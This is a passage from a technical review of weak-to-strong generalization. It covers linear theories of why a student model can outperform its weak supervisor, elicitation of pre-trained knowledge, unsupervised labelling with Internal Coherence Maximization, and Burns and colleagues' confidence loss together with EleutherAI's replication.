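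In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor had 200 features and the student had 100. With 1,000 weak labels, the formula gives the student 14.5% of its supervisor's noise error when the overlap is 10, and 50.5% when it is 90. With unlimited weak labels, these figures fall to 5% and 45%. The ceiling's error from noise falls to zero as its correct labels increase, so PGR approaches 0.95 for an overlap of 10 and 0.55 for an overlap of 90.

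Dong and colleagues also trained models to estimate people's ages from 20,000 photographs, using one student and five supervisors. PGR was closely related to the overlap and to the number of features each model effectively used. The theory could also explain why the language-model students described earlier gained less from supervisors whose mistakes resembled their own.

Training a student on a weak supervisor's labels may be a poor use of the available data even if the student beats its supervisor. Someone who has correct labels for training the supervisor could train the strong model on them directly. With the larger overlap, the weakly trained student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. With the smaller overlap, it beat both when there were few correct labels, but the directly trained model overtook it once there were enough. When the supervisor's labels contained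 little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat even its supervisor because it had little to remove.

### Regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps a model's rule simple. Ridge regression, the standard form for linear models, penalises large coefficients, which pulls predictions towards zero. The penalty removes some of the supervisor's error from the student's predictions, but also some of the true signal.

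In the essay example, measure scores from their average and suppose that the true scores have a mean square of 9. Suppose also that the inheritable error of 3 is uncorrelated with them, and that the student's features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With unlimited weak labels, ridge regression then multiplies the rule the student would otherwise learn by a factor k between 0 and 1. The student's error becomes:

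9 × (1 − k)² + 3 × k²

This is lowest at k = 0.75, where it equals 2.25. PGR rises from 0.40 to 0.55 with the same features and weak labels, but the student still doesn't reach the ceiling. A weaker penalty keeps more of the supervisor's error, and a stronger one removes too much of the true signal.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, and proves that the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was weaker than ideal. A student with fewer weak labels than features also needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty is good enough.

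A penalty that treats directions differently can do more than a uniform one. In the essay example, a penalty on length alone would remove the inherited error without distorting the true scores, provided they did not depend on length, but someone would have to know that length was the problem. *On the Mechanisms* studies a student whose penalty is lighter along one favoured direction, which the paper interprets as knowledge from pre-training. Using this information, which was not in the weak labels, the student beat even a supervisor with the ideal ridge penalty when the direction was close enough to the truth, but never when it was poorly aligned.

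### The limit on early stopping

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty, but it cannot bring the student's error below the square of its supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues proved this limit in 2025 for networks with random, fixed first-layer weights. Oliveira and Paquette derived a similar limit from their approximate formulas, which hold for many kinds of network and any ground truth.

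The limit exists because a small supervisor makes two kinds of error. It systematically underestimates each component of the truth, and it adds scatter that depends on which random neurons it happens to have. A well-timed student can avoid much of the scatter, but it has no means of restoring what the supervisor left out. If a component accounts for a share q of the truth's mean square and the supervisor misses a fraction r of it on average, then:

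- supervisor's error = sum of q × r
- student's error ≥ sum of q × r²

Suppose the truth has two equal components, and the supervisor misses 2% of one and 18% of the other. The supervisor's error is 0.10, and the student's error is at least 0.0164. The student's error could be as low as 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error, only if the supervisor missed the same fraction of each component.

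If the ceiling's error is zero, this limit means that PGR cannot exceed 1 minus the supervisor's error. PGR can be at most 0.9 with a supervisor error of 0.1, and at most 0.5 with a supervisor error of 0.5. These errors are on the scale used earlier, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With a better supervisor, the gap is therefore smaller, and the student can recover a larger share of it.

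Oliveira and Paquette show that the student's error can match the square of the supervisor's error, up to a constant factor, when the truth has a single level of complexity. When there are two levels that need different stopping times, the student can do worse. In one example, its error scales only as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3. In another, the supervisor's error shrinks towards zero, but most of the remaining error comes from a small component the supervisor never learned. The student can then reduce the error by at most a constant factor, no matter when its training stops.

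### A student with no advantage

A student can filter out its supervisor's errors without better features, a penalty or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are linear models with the same features and the same training rule. Neither uses a penalty, and both train until they fit their labels perfectly, so only a shortage of weak labels can help the student.

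If the student has at least as many weak labels as features, the labels determine every coefficient, so the student reproduces the supervisor exactly and PGR is 0. If it has fewer, many rules fit the labels, and training selects the one with the smallest coefficients. This rule keeps the supervisor's coefficients only along directions that the student's examples cover. Directions in which the inputs vary more are more likely to be kept. When the supervisor's noise lies mostly in directions in which the inputs vary less, the student loses more of the noise than of the true signal.

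Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the i-th direction be i^(−α) and consider very large models trained on noisy labels. When α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms its supervisor if the number of weak labels is any fixed fraction of the number of features. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction must be above a critical value. If there is little noise, a student with very few weak labels can do worse than its supervisor.

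They then use a model in which random features limit what the student and supervisor can each express, and give the student more features. When there are fewer weak labels than student features, the student outperforms its supervisor only within a certain range of label counts, and extra labels eventually remove its advantage. If features are scarcer than labels, the limited features do the filtering. The student then needs enough features to outperform its supervisor, and more labels help. This explains why extra labels are harmless in Dong and colleagues' theory, where the student's limited features already keep it from learning part of the supervisor's noise.

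Some evidence of the harmful case in language models comes from a large study of distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025, cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi). Adding examples labelled by the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student had much greater capacity.

### Beating the supervisor and reaching the ceiling

Most of these theorems give conditions for beating the supervisor. Reaching the ceiling is a much stronger result, and the same theorems usually identify an error that prevents it.

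| Analysis | When the student can beat its supervisor | What remains with unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | It can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's errors | The errors it can express |
| Dong and colleagues | Some of the supervisor's noise lies outside the student's features | Noise in shared features |
| *On the Mechanisms*, ridge regression | The supervisor's penalty is too weak, or the student's is better aligned with the truth | Some noise, and some truth lost to the penalty |
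| Oliveira and Paquette | It stops after learning the truth but before learning the scatter | At least the square of the supervisor's error |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, equal models | It has fewer weak labels than features, within the right range | The whole gap |

A few results reach or nearly reach the ceiling. In Dong and colleagues' theory, a student that shares no features with its supervisor can recover almost all of the performance gap. With 100 features and 10,000 weak labels, its PGR is at least 0.99, provided both models can express the truth almost perfectly. This requires two separate sets of features, each sufficient for the task, such as a car's logo and its body.

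A student can also avoid inheriting errors in classification, because only the sign of a prediction matters. It can learn the true signal weakly and still classify almost every example correctly, as long as everything else it learned is weaker. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) compares these two strengths in a linear model and derives conditions under which the student succeeds and others under which it fails. For very large models, success means almost perfect accuracy and failure means random guessing. In this setup, the student starts with features better suited to the task than the supervisor's.

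None of the limits in the table applies to every method. In the essay example, a penalty raised PGR from 0.40 to 0.55 without changing the labels, and a penalty on the right feature would have closed the gap. The linear theory gives no way to tell which feature to penalise, because the student cannot distinguish an inherited error from the truth. That information has to come from pre-training, another supervisor or some correct labels.

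### From fixed features to language models

Burns and colleagues usually fine-tuned every weight of their students, whereas most of these theorems assume that the features stay fixed. Dong and colleagues argue that the difference is often small. Fine-tuning tends to change a large model's weights so little that its outputs change almost in proportion. The model then behaves like a linear model with one feature per weight, equal to the output's sensitivity to that weight. Earlier research also found that fine-tuning needs only a small number of independent directions, and that stronger models tend to need fewer. If so, a language model could filter out errors for the reasons the linear theory describes.

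Charikar and colleagues found direct evidence for part of this. Gain largely followed misfit when BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, scored essays by English learners, and the results were much the same when French models rated reviews of public services. But they trained only a final linear layer in both tests, so the results show that the theory works with real language features, not that it describes full fine-tuning.

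*On the Mechanisms* gives a reason to expect a difference. Burns and colleagues obtained substantially larger gains by updating the whole model than by training only a final layer. A theory that assumes fixed features cannot explain gains that come from changing those features.

Full fine-tuning also blurs the distinction between errors a student can express and errors it cannot. A large model can fit almost any set of labels if it trains for long enough. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that even a student with fixed features can, under certain conditions, fit any reasonable weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples. Such a student may still disagree with its supervisor on new examples, so the misfit has to be measured on those. In a fully fine-tuned model, the more useful distinction is probably between errors it learns quickly and errors it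 learns slowly. The inherited share would then rise with longer training instead of staying fixed at a figure such as 60%.

Most of the theorems concern squared error or cross-entropy, while most experiments on language models report accuracy. A student can greatly reduce its loss without correcting a wrong answer, for example by lowering that answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy.

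The linear results are therefore more reliable as an explanation than as a forecast. They cannot predict the PGR of a particular language model, because nobody knows which errors the model can express or how quickly it would learn each one.

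## What the student already knows from pre-training

The student may have already learned its task in pre-training, in which case weak labels don't have to teach it. For example, a language model that has read a great deal of science probably has some internal way of telling true claims from false ones. If so, the labels only need to indicate that truth is the relevant concept, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time can do that. Burns and colleagues call this elicitation, and it was their reason for hoping that weak supervision could work. On this explanation, the gap measures how hard the concept is to elicit rather than how many errors the student copies.

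A concept is salient if light training or a short prompt can bring it out. Burns and colleagues left the exact definition of salience open. Low salience explains little if the only evidence for it is a large gap, so testing the idea requires a separate measure, such as a model's accuracy when prompted with a few correctly labelled examples.

### How elicitation and imitation differ

Suppose a student could read its labels as marking either true claims or left-wing ones. Suppose also that, on claims where the two readings disagree, the truth reading fits the labels 70% of the time and the supervisor's errors are independent. After 100 such claims, the chance that the truth reading fits no more than half of the labels is less than one in 10,000. Elicitation should therefore need few labels, and further labels should change little, whereas they should make the student worse if it is learning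 to imitate its supervisor.

| Change to the experiment | If the concept is hard to elicit | If the student imitates |
|---|---|---|
| A larger student | The gap narrows if the concept becomes more salient | The gap widens if the student fits the errors better |
| Longer training on weak labels | Little changes once training has found the concept | Accuracy falls towards the supervisor's |
| Correct labels, but only for easy examples | A shortfall on hard examples can remain | There are no errors to copy |

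The results so far partly support both explanations. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap and copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, as elicitation predicts, but accuracy often fell late in training, as imitation predicts. The explanations are compatible because a student can also learn the concept of "what the supervisor would say".

### Prompting and probing

Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of their language tasks. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without examples, and a five-shot prompt adds five labelled examples. Both worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, five correctly labelled examples rivalled full fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples cannot teach much science or ethics, so these models must already have had most of the relevant knowledge.

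Prompting the student with five weak labels still left a gap in accuracy compared with prompting it with five correct ones. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time gets one or two labels in five wrong. Even so, the largest students did at least as well with these prompts as with naive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

A linear probe gives a different measure of salience. It is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal features, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the features in the last layer of their models, and averaged the results over some of the language tasks:

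- A probe with correct labels, on the pre-trained model, scored 72%.
- Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.
- A probe with correct labels, on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels, scored 78%.

A probe trained on correct labels scored six points higher on the weakly trained model than on the pre-trained one, closing 60% of the ten-point difference between probing the pre-trained model and full fine-tuning. The correct labels cannot explain this gain, because both probes used them. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features. The probe also noticeably outperformed the weakly trained model's own answers, so part of the gap on these tasks arises when the student turns its features into an answer. Better training might correct this, but the probe itself is not a remedy, because it needs correct labels.

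### Chess puzzles

Chess fits the elicitation explanation less well. The pre-training data included games by players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of at least 1800, so the models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, and larger models solved more. Yet some students trained by much weaker supervisors became less accurate than they were before fine-tuning. If the labels had only elicited an existing skill, accuracy would not have fallen.

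Imitation of errors is also only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models did well on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Because the labels contained no mistakes, the models must have failed to apply what they learned to harder positions. On language tasks, training only on correctly labelled easy examples also usually gave lower accuracy than including harder ones, although large models often still did well.

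A weak supervisor can therefore cause two problems. The student may copy its wrong labels, and the correct labels may come mostly from easy cases, from which the student can learn little about solving hard ones. Removing the wrong labels would not fix the second problem.

### Pre-training as a starting point

If weak labels only bring out existing knowledge, a student without pre-training should gain little from them. Yao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model in their 2026 paper on pre-training. In the model, inputs are points in a d-dimensional space, and the correct answer depends only on an input's position along one direction. The inputs also vary more along some direction than along the others, and pre-training means finding that direction from unlabelled data. Pre-training helps if the direction it finds is close to the one that determines the answer.

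A student with random starting weights has almost no chance of starting near the right direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the right one, an angle of more than 89 degrees. The theory also assumes a hard task, with no linear or quadratic trend to guide early training. With a number of examples proportional to d, such a student makes essentially no progress even on correct labels. The "ceiling" is then below the supervisor, so PGR loses its usual meaning.

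A pre-trained student can start close enough to the right direction for training to move it closer. The proof guarantees this only up to a starting angle of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the form of the task, but simulations suggest that it can also happen from as far as about 50 degrees away. The guaranteed improvement still stops at the distance derived earlier, which depends on the bias in the weak labels.

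The guarantee limits how far the student ends up from the truth, which implies a gain only over a supervisor outside the favourable region. A supervisor inside the region already satisfies the limit, because a student that matched it exactly would have no loss left to reduce. In the simulations, however, students that started with a correlation of at least 0.7 quickly beat their supervisor, while one that started at 0.1 never did. With much longer training, the successful students drifted back towards the supervisor's error.

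Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pre-training. Supervisors with about one billion parameters labelled pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, were no more accurate than their supervisors. Accuracy rose with further pre-training, then levelled off.

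The accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint was a good predictor of how well that checkpoint later learned from weak labels. In one setting, it accounted for about 90% of the variation, and it was a better predictor than pre-training loss. The experiment's design explains some of this correlation, because the students were also linear classifiers on fixed features, so features that suit a probe also suit the student. More pre-training can also raise the ceiling, so higher student accuracy doesn't by itself mean a smaller gap.

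A student does not always need pre-training to outperform its supervisor. In the image model of Oh and colleagues, the student does so starting from random weights. Many of the images contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these images correctly using the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from those labels. The theorem on pre-training applies to tasks without such examples.

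### Finding a direction in a known subspace

Pre-training may locate a concept only roughly. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a two-layer student network that predicts a reward, which is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Each contribution depends on one direction in the student's feature space. Pre-training has already identified an s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself.

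The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely within the subspace for one task. A supervisor specialised in that task scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores. The number of training steps it needs grows as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace, and hardly depends on the size of the full space. With 128 dimensions in the subspace and 1,024 in total, s^1.5 is about 1,400, although the theory omits constants and logarithmic factors. In a simulation of this size, the student's suitable neurons reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction within 10,000 steps.

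A second network, trained on correct scores, had not found the direction after 20 million steps. However, it received inputs from the whole space and used untransformed scores, so it lacked two advantages that the weakly supervised student had. The comparison mainly shows the benefit of knowing which part of the space to search, not that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The theorem's upper bound on the student's error is never lower than the supervisor's error in locating the direction, so it does not guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor on the supervisor's own task. The student's advantage is that it learns the new task while keeping its other skills, which the specialised supervisor never had. In the simulation, neurons that served a related task drifted towards the new one under ordinary fine-tuning, reaching a correlation of about 0.8 with it.

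Awano and Suzuki assume that the student's neurons already form separate groups for separate tasks and that the reward for the target task is symmetric around zero. They analyse only the first layer of the network and do not test language models. Their result and the theorem on pre-training both explain how weak labels can draw out existing knowledge. In both, the labels' errors limit the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, so drawing out this knowledge does not automatically remove the errors the student inherits.

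### Training without outside labels

Training a model without outside labels gives a more direct test of what it already knows. Wen and colleagues did this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives every possible set of labels a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm uses the pre-trained model to calculate the probability of each label given all the others, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A high total suggests that the labels follow one concept. Contradictions are simple logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Checking for them matters because the labels would also be highly predictable if they were all the same. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

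The search typically begins with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape poor sets of labels. The pre-trained model then trains on the resulting labels.

| Task | ICM, no outside labels | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
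|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Judging truthful answers | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Identifying the male author of two blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The pre-trained models had shown little of this ability when prompted directly, with zero-shot accuracy of 48% on the mathematics task and 60% on truthful answers. A poor answer to a simple prompt therefore does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

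Human annotators scored about 60% on the blog task. If they counted as the weak supervisor, the student's PGR would be (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60) = 0.96, even though the student used none of their labels. Prompts containing human labels brought out much less of the model's ability. For these models and tasks, a large gap after training on weak labels would therefore mean that the labels or the training method had led the student away from answers it could reach without weak labels.

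Wen and colleagues also checked whether any labels of the same accuracy would have worked. They flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched ICM's, then put each set of labels into prompts for the same models. ICM's labels gave substantially better results. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that random errors do less harm than a supervisor's systematic ones, but a prompt holds relatively few examples, so random errors have little chance to cancel out. ICM's errors also fit the model's own understanding of the task, whereas a weak supervisor's errors may not.

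*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these results. It treats the pre-trained model as a prior, which gives each set of answers a probability before any labels are used. Searching for coherent answers then amounts to choosing the most probable set. This works to the extent that pre-training has made the right answers more probable than the alternatives, so the method can fail when a wrong set is more probable.

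ICM did less well where the model's existing knowledge was limited. On truthful answers, it fell moderately short of correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but came close with a 70-billion-parameter one. In tests of reward models built on Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels gave better average results than ICM. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on those human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently supplied something there that consistency among the model's own labels did not. Part of such a gap comes from what human labels teach the model, so better elicitation alone would not close it.

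The method also relies on people to describe the task and choose the rules for contradictions. In the test with poems about the sun, ICM failed because the task description left out the hidden preference. On a task like this, a student has to learn what the task is from the weak labels, so it has no independent concept against which to check the supervisor's consistent mistakes.

### When another concept is more salient

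Even when a model represents a concept, an elicitation method may pick up a more salient one instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests this with pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. The character's opinion was probably much more salient than punctuation or tense.

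The failure was clearer with political statements. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Only some combinations of probes avoided this. Training a probe on easy, correctly labelled comparisons of numbers did not solve the problem, and adding unsupervised training did not reliably solve it.

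Weak labels could help here by showing which salient concept is wanted, such as whether a claim is true rather than whether it is left-wing. They would fail if the supervisor's errors correlated strongly enough with the rival concept. A supervisor that mostly judged claims by their politics would teach the student to do the same, however many labels it provided. The paper tested neither fine-tuning nor weak-to-strong training, so it does not show how often weak labels would lead the student to the right concept. It also tested a less compute-intensive relative of ICM rather than ICM itself.

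Another problem is that the methods can be confident even when a question has no definite answer. The paper mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, and the methods were about equally confident on both. High confidence is therefore a poor sign that training has found a real concept, and without correct labels, developers might not notice when it hasn't.

### Answers in the pre-training text

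Elicitation may have been easy partly because the language models' pre-training data probably included similar questions and answers. Burns and colleagues call this pre-training leakage, and suspect that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning because a prompted model is continuing a familiar kind of text. If so, leakage most affects the evidence from the strong five-shot prompting results.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that memorised answers explain their results. The pre-trained models scored near chance on most of the benchmarks when asked directly, the questions had a new format, and the data for their Claude 4 Sonnet experiment were not in that model's pre-training text. These points make simple recall less likely, but the models still benefit more broadly from having read many human examples of mathematical reasoning or helpful advice.

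Burns and colleagues' image experiment, with AlexNet as the supervisor, partly addresses the objection. The two students were built on DINO models, which learn visual features from images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and Burns and colleagues used those labels to train a linear classifier on each DINO model's fixed features. On another 10,000 photographs, both students beat AlexNet, with the PGRs given earlier (0.58 and 0.42). Neither student had seen the class names in pre-training, so weak-to-strong gains do not require leaked answers.

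However, this experiment cannot show how much leakage raised the results for language models. Training only a linear classifier may also have helped, because that student cannot copy errors that its features do not represent. A closer test would fine-tune a whole language model on a task with no human-level examples in its pre-training text.

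## Adding a confidence term to the loss

A student model that is more capable than its supervisor should sometimes keep its own answer when a weak label contradicts it. Burns and colleagues designed their confidence loss to allow this. It rewards the student for matching the weak label, as naive fine-tuning does, and also for being confident in its own current answer. It resembles older methods for learning from scarce or unreliable labels, in which a model trains partly on its own predictions.

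### Two forms of the loss

For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes" and let w be the weak label. The student's hardened prediction, h, is f rounded to a definite answer: 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If CE(f, y) is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction against a label y, the loss is:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy changes in a straight line as the label changes, so the two terms combine into one:

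loss = CE(f, (1 − α) × w + α × h)

In this form, the confidence loss is ordinary training on a label that mixes the supervisor's answer with the student's. The label changes whenever the student's answer changes.

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They trained for two epochs on the language tasks, so α reached its maximum 40% of the way through the first epoch. The gradual increase probably matters because the student starts with an output layer adapted from a text-prediction model, and its first answers may have little to do with the task. It has to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers are worth reinforcing.

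### When the student keeps its answer

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8. If the student's prediction is hardened to 1, the mixed label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 at α = 0.5, and 0.825 at α = 0.75.

The student converts its logit into f, its probability of "yes". The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is f minus the label. Training lowers f when this gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

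| Loss | Label | Gradient | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.5 | Falls towards 0.3, changing the answer to "no" |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Falls towards 0.65, still "yes" |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 | Rises slightly towards 0.825 |

At α = 0.5 the student still moves towards the weak label, but not far enough to change its answer. At α = 0.75 it becomes slightly more confident in its own answer, even though the weak label is different.

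A weight of 0.5 is the smallest that keeps any weak label from overturning a hardened "yes", because even a weak label of 0 then gives a mixed label of 0.5. At lower weights, a weak label close enough to 0 can still change the student's answer. The label of 0.3 can do so until α passes 0.29, which happens about 11% of the way through training if α is rising to 0.5, and about 8% if it is rising to 0.75.

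If the student changes its answer to "no", the confidence term supports the new answer. The hardened prediction becomes 0, and the mixed label at α = 0.5 drops from 0.65 to 0.15. The loss therefore tends to keep the student at whichever answer it holds once α is large. These calculations treat each question separately, but in practice training on other questions can also move the student's answer in either direction.

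### Splitting each batch in half

Burns and colleagues set the cut-off between a hardened "yes" and a hardened "no" separately for each batch of 32 examples, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions became "yes". Without this rule, a student that leaned towards "yes" on every question could satisfy the confidence term by always answering "yes". With it, a prediction of 0.8 hardens to "no" if more than half of the batch scores higher.

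Splitting each batch in half makes sense only if about half of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to make this true. If only 10% of the answers were "yes", a batch of 32 would contain about three, but 16 predictions would still harden to "yes", and at least 13 of those would be wrong. If one of these 13 examples had a correct and confident weak label of 0.1, mixing at α = 0.5 would raise it to 0.55.

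For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right split between "yes" and "no" answers from the weak supervisor's predictions. Any bias in the supervisor's overall rate of "yes" answers then passes to the student. For example, a developer training a model to spot security flaws in code may not know what share of programs contain one, and a weak supervisor may misjudge it. The balancing rule made little difference for most models and datasets, but it significantly improved results in a few settings. Confidence losses performed poorly when the data was highly unbalanced or when the balancing rule was left out.

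Chance variation causes a smaller problem even in a balanced dataset. A random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 correct "yes" answers, so the split would mislabel an average of about 2.2 examples, or 7%, even if the student ranked every example perfectly. In a batch of 16, the figure is about 10%. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, used batches of 16 and lowered α to 0.2 to limit this kind of instability. At that α, a student can keep a "yes" only when the weak label is above 0.375. They found a slight improvement for GPT-2 students judging which of two replies was more harmless.

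The half-and-half rule also doesn't carry over easily to questions with many possible answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a version for several classes, in which a prediction hardens to a single class only if its probability passes a set threshold. This version can be used without knowing the class balance, but it doesn't stop the student from favouring one class throughout.

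### Results on OpenAI's language tasks

The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many of the 22 datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues summarised the language results by saying that GPT-4 trained by a model of about GPT-2's ability performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

With the same student and weak labels, changing the loss removed about 55 of the missing 75 percentage points, so naive fine-tuning caused most of the shortfall at this pair of sizes. The balancing rule added one piece of information that the weak labels did not contain, but its effect was usually small. Tuning on the test models is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and the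 other datasets.

As intended, students trained with the confidence loss agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. They also overfitted less. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 percentage points with naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

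The gains depended on the size of the student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, and the loss brought little benefit when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed to help on some datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels. The earlier test with the weak label in the prompt showed that the loss doesn't reliably prevent imitation when copying is trivial.

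The large improvement occurred only on the language tasks. On chess puzzles and reward modelling, the best results came from other changes to training. The balancing rule has no obvious equivalent in chess, because choosing a move is not a yes-or-no question.

### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to encourage confidence by penalising predictions near 0.5. The first penalised entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The second rewarded the squared distance of the prediction from 0.5. Both helped in early tests on linear classifiers, but generally did worse than the main confidence loss when the whole model was fine-tuned.

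Their gradients may explain this. The table shows how strongly each term pushes the student's logit towards "yes" before any weighting, assuming that the prediction hardens to "yes".

| Term | Student at 0.55 | Student at 0.80 | Student at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened prediction | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Squared distance from 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

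The hardened prediction has its strongest effect when the student only slightly favours an answer, which is when the other two terms have almost no effect. It therefore gives a slight preference for the right answer much more support than they do when the weak label disagrees. The other two terms also do nothing to balance the classes.

Another variant sets the label in proportion to the product of the two models' probabilities for each answer. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", which gives a label of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. The gradient is 0.17, close to that of the confidence loss at α = 0.5. However, the label falls as the student's prediction falls, and any weak label below 0.5 keeps pulling the prediction down, so this loss delays a change of answer without preventing it. The delay can be long for a confident student,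 because at a prediction of 0.99 the gradient is only 0.013, compared with 0.69 under naive fine-tuning.

In preliminary tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning but fell well short of the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not improve results further. Burns and colleagues still saw some promise in the product loss because it treats each example separately, so it might work for text generation tasks.

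EleutherAI tested a fourth approach, the confidence window, which uses ordinary cross-entropy but leaves out every example on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. Confidence is measured as distance from 0.5. If the median were 0.25, a student that gave a probability of 0.8 would be 0.3 away from 0.5, so the example would be left out and a weak label that contradicted the student would have no effect.

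### EleutherAI's comparison

EleutherAI compared these losses on public models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the 22 datasets from OpenAI's experiment, a second version of the science questions without the supporting text, and two other datasets. The comparison covers the 21 datasets left after the exclusions described earlier.

EleutherAI trained the models for three epochs using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It decided when to stop each student by its fit to held-out weak labels, without using correct answers. For the confidence loss, it set α to 0.5. Because its hardware processed one example at a time, EleutherAI used the median of the student's last 32 predictions as the cut-off.

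The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests. A paired t-test on the average difference gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. The entropy penalty and the confidence window were not convincingly better than cross-entropy either.

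The confidence term improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either loss function, the chance of 16 or more improvements would be about 1.3%. Tests that account for the size of the differences give weaker evidence of a benefit, so the declines on the other five datasets must have been fairly large compared with the gains. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two are versions of the same science questions. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit on most datasets and substantial harm on a few.

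EleutherAI's choice of measure may have hidden part of the benefit. It scored its models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. This score doesn't change if a model gives too many "yes" answers but still ranks the examples correctly. OpenAI measured accuracy, which such a bias does lower. Any benefit that came only from balancing the classes would have appeared in OpenAI's results but not in EleutherAI's.

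EleutherAI suggests, partly because of these results, that naive training may already elicit nearly everything its student knows. If so, the remaining gap comes mostly from what correct labels teach the ceiling model, and a loss that relies on the student's existing knowledge cannot close it.

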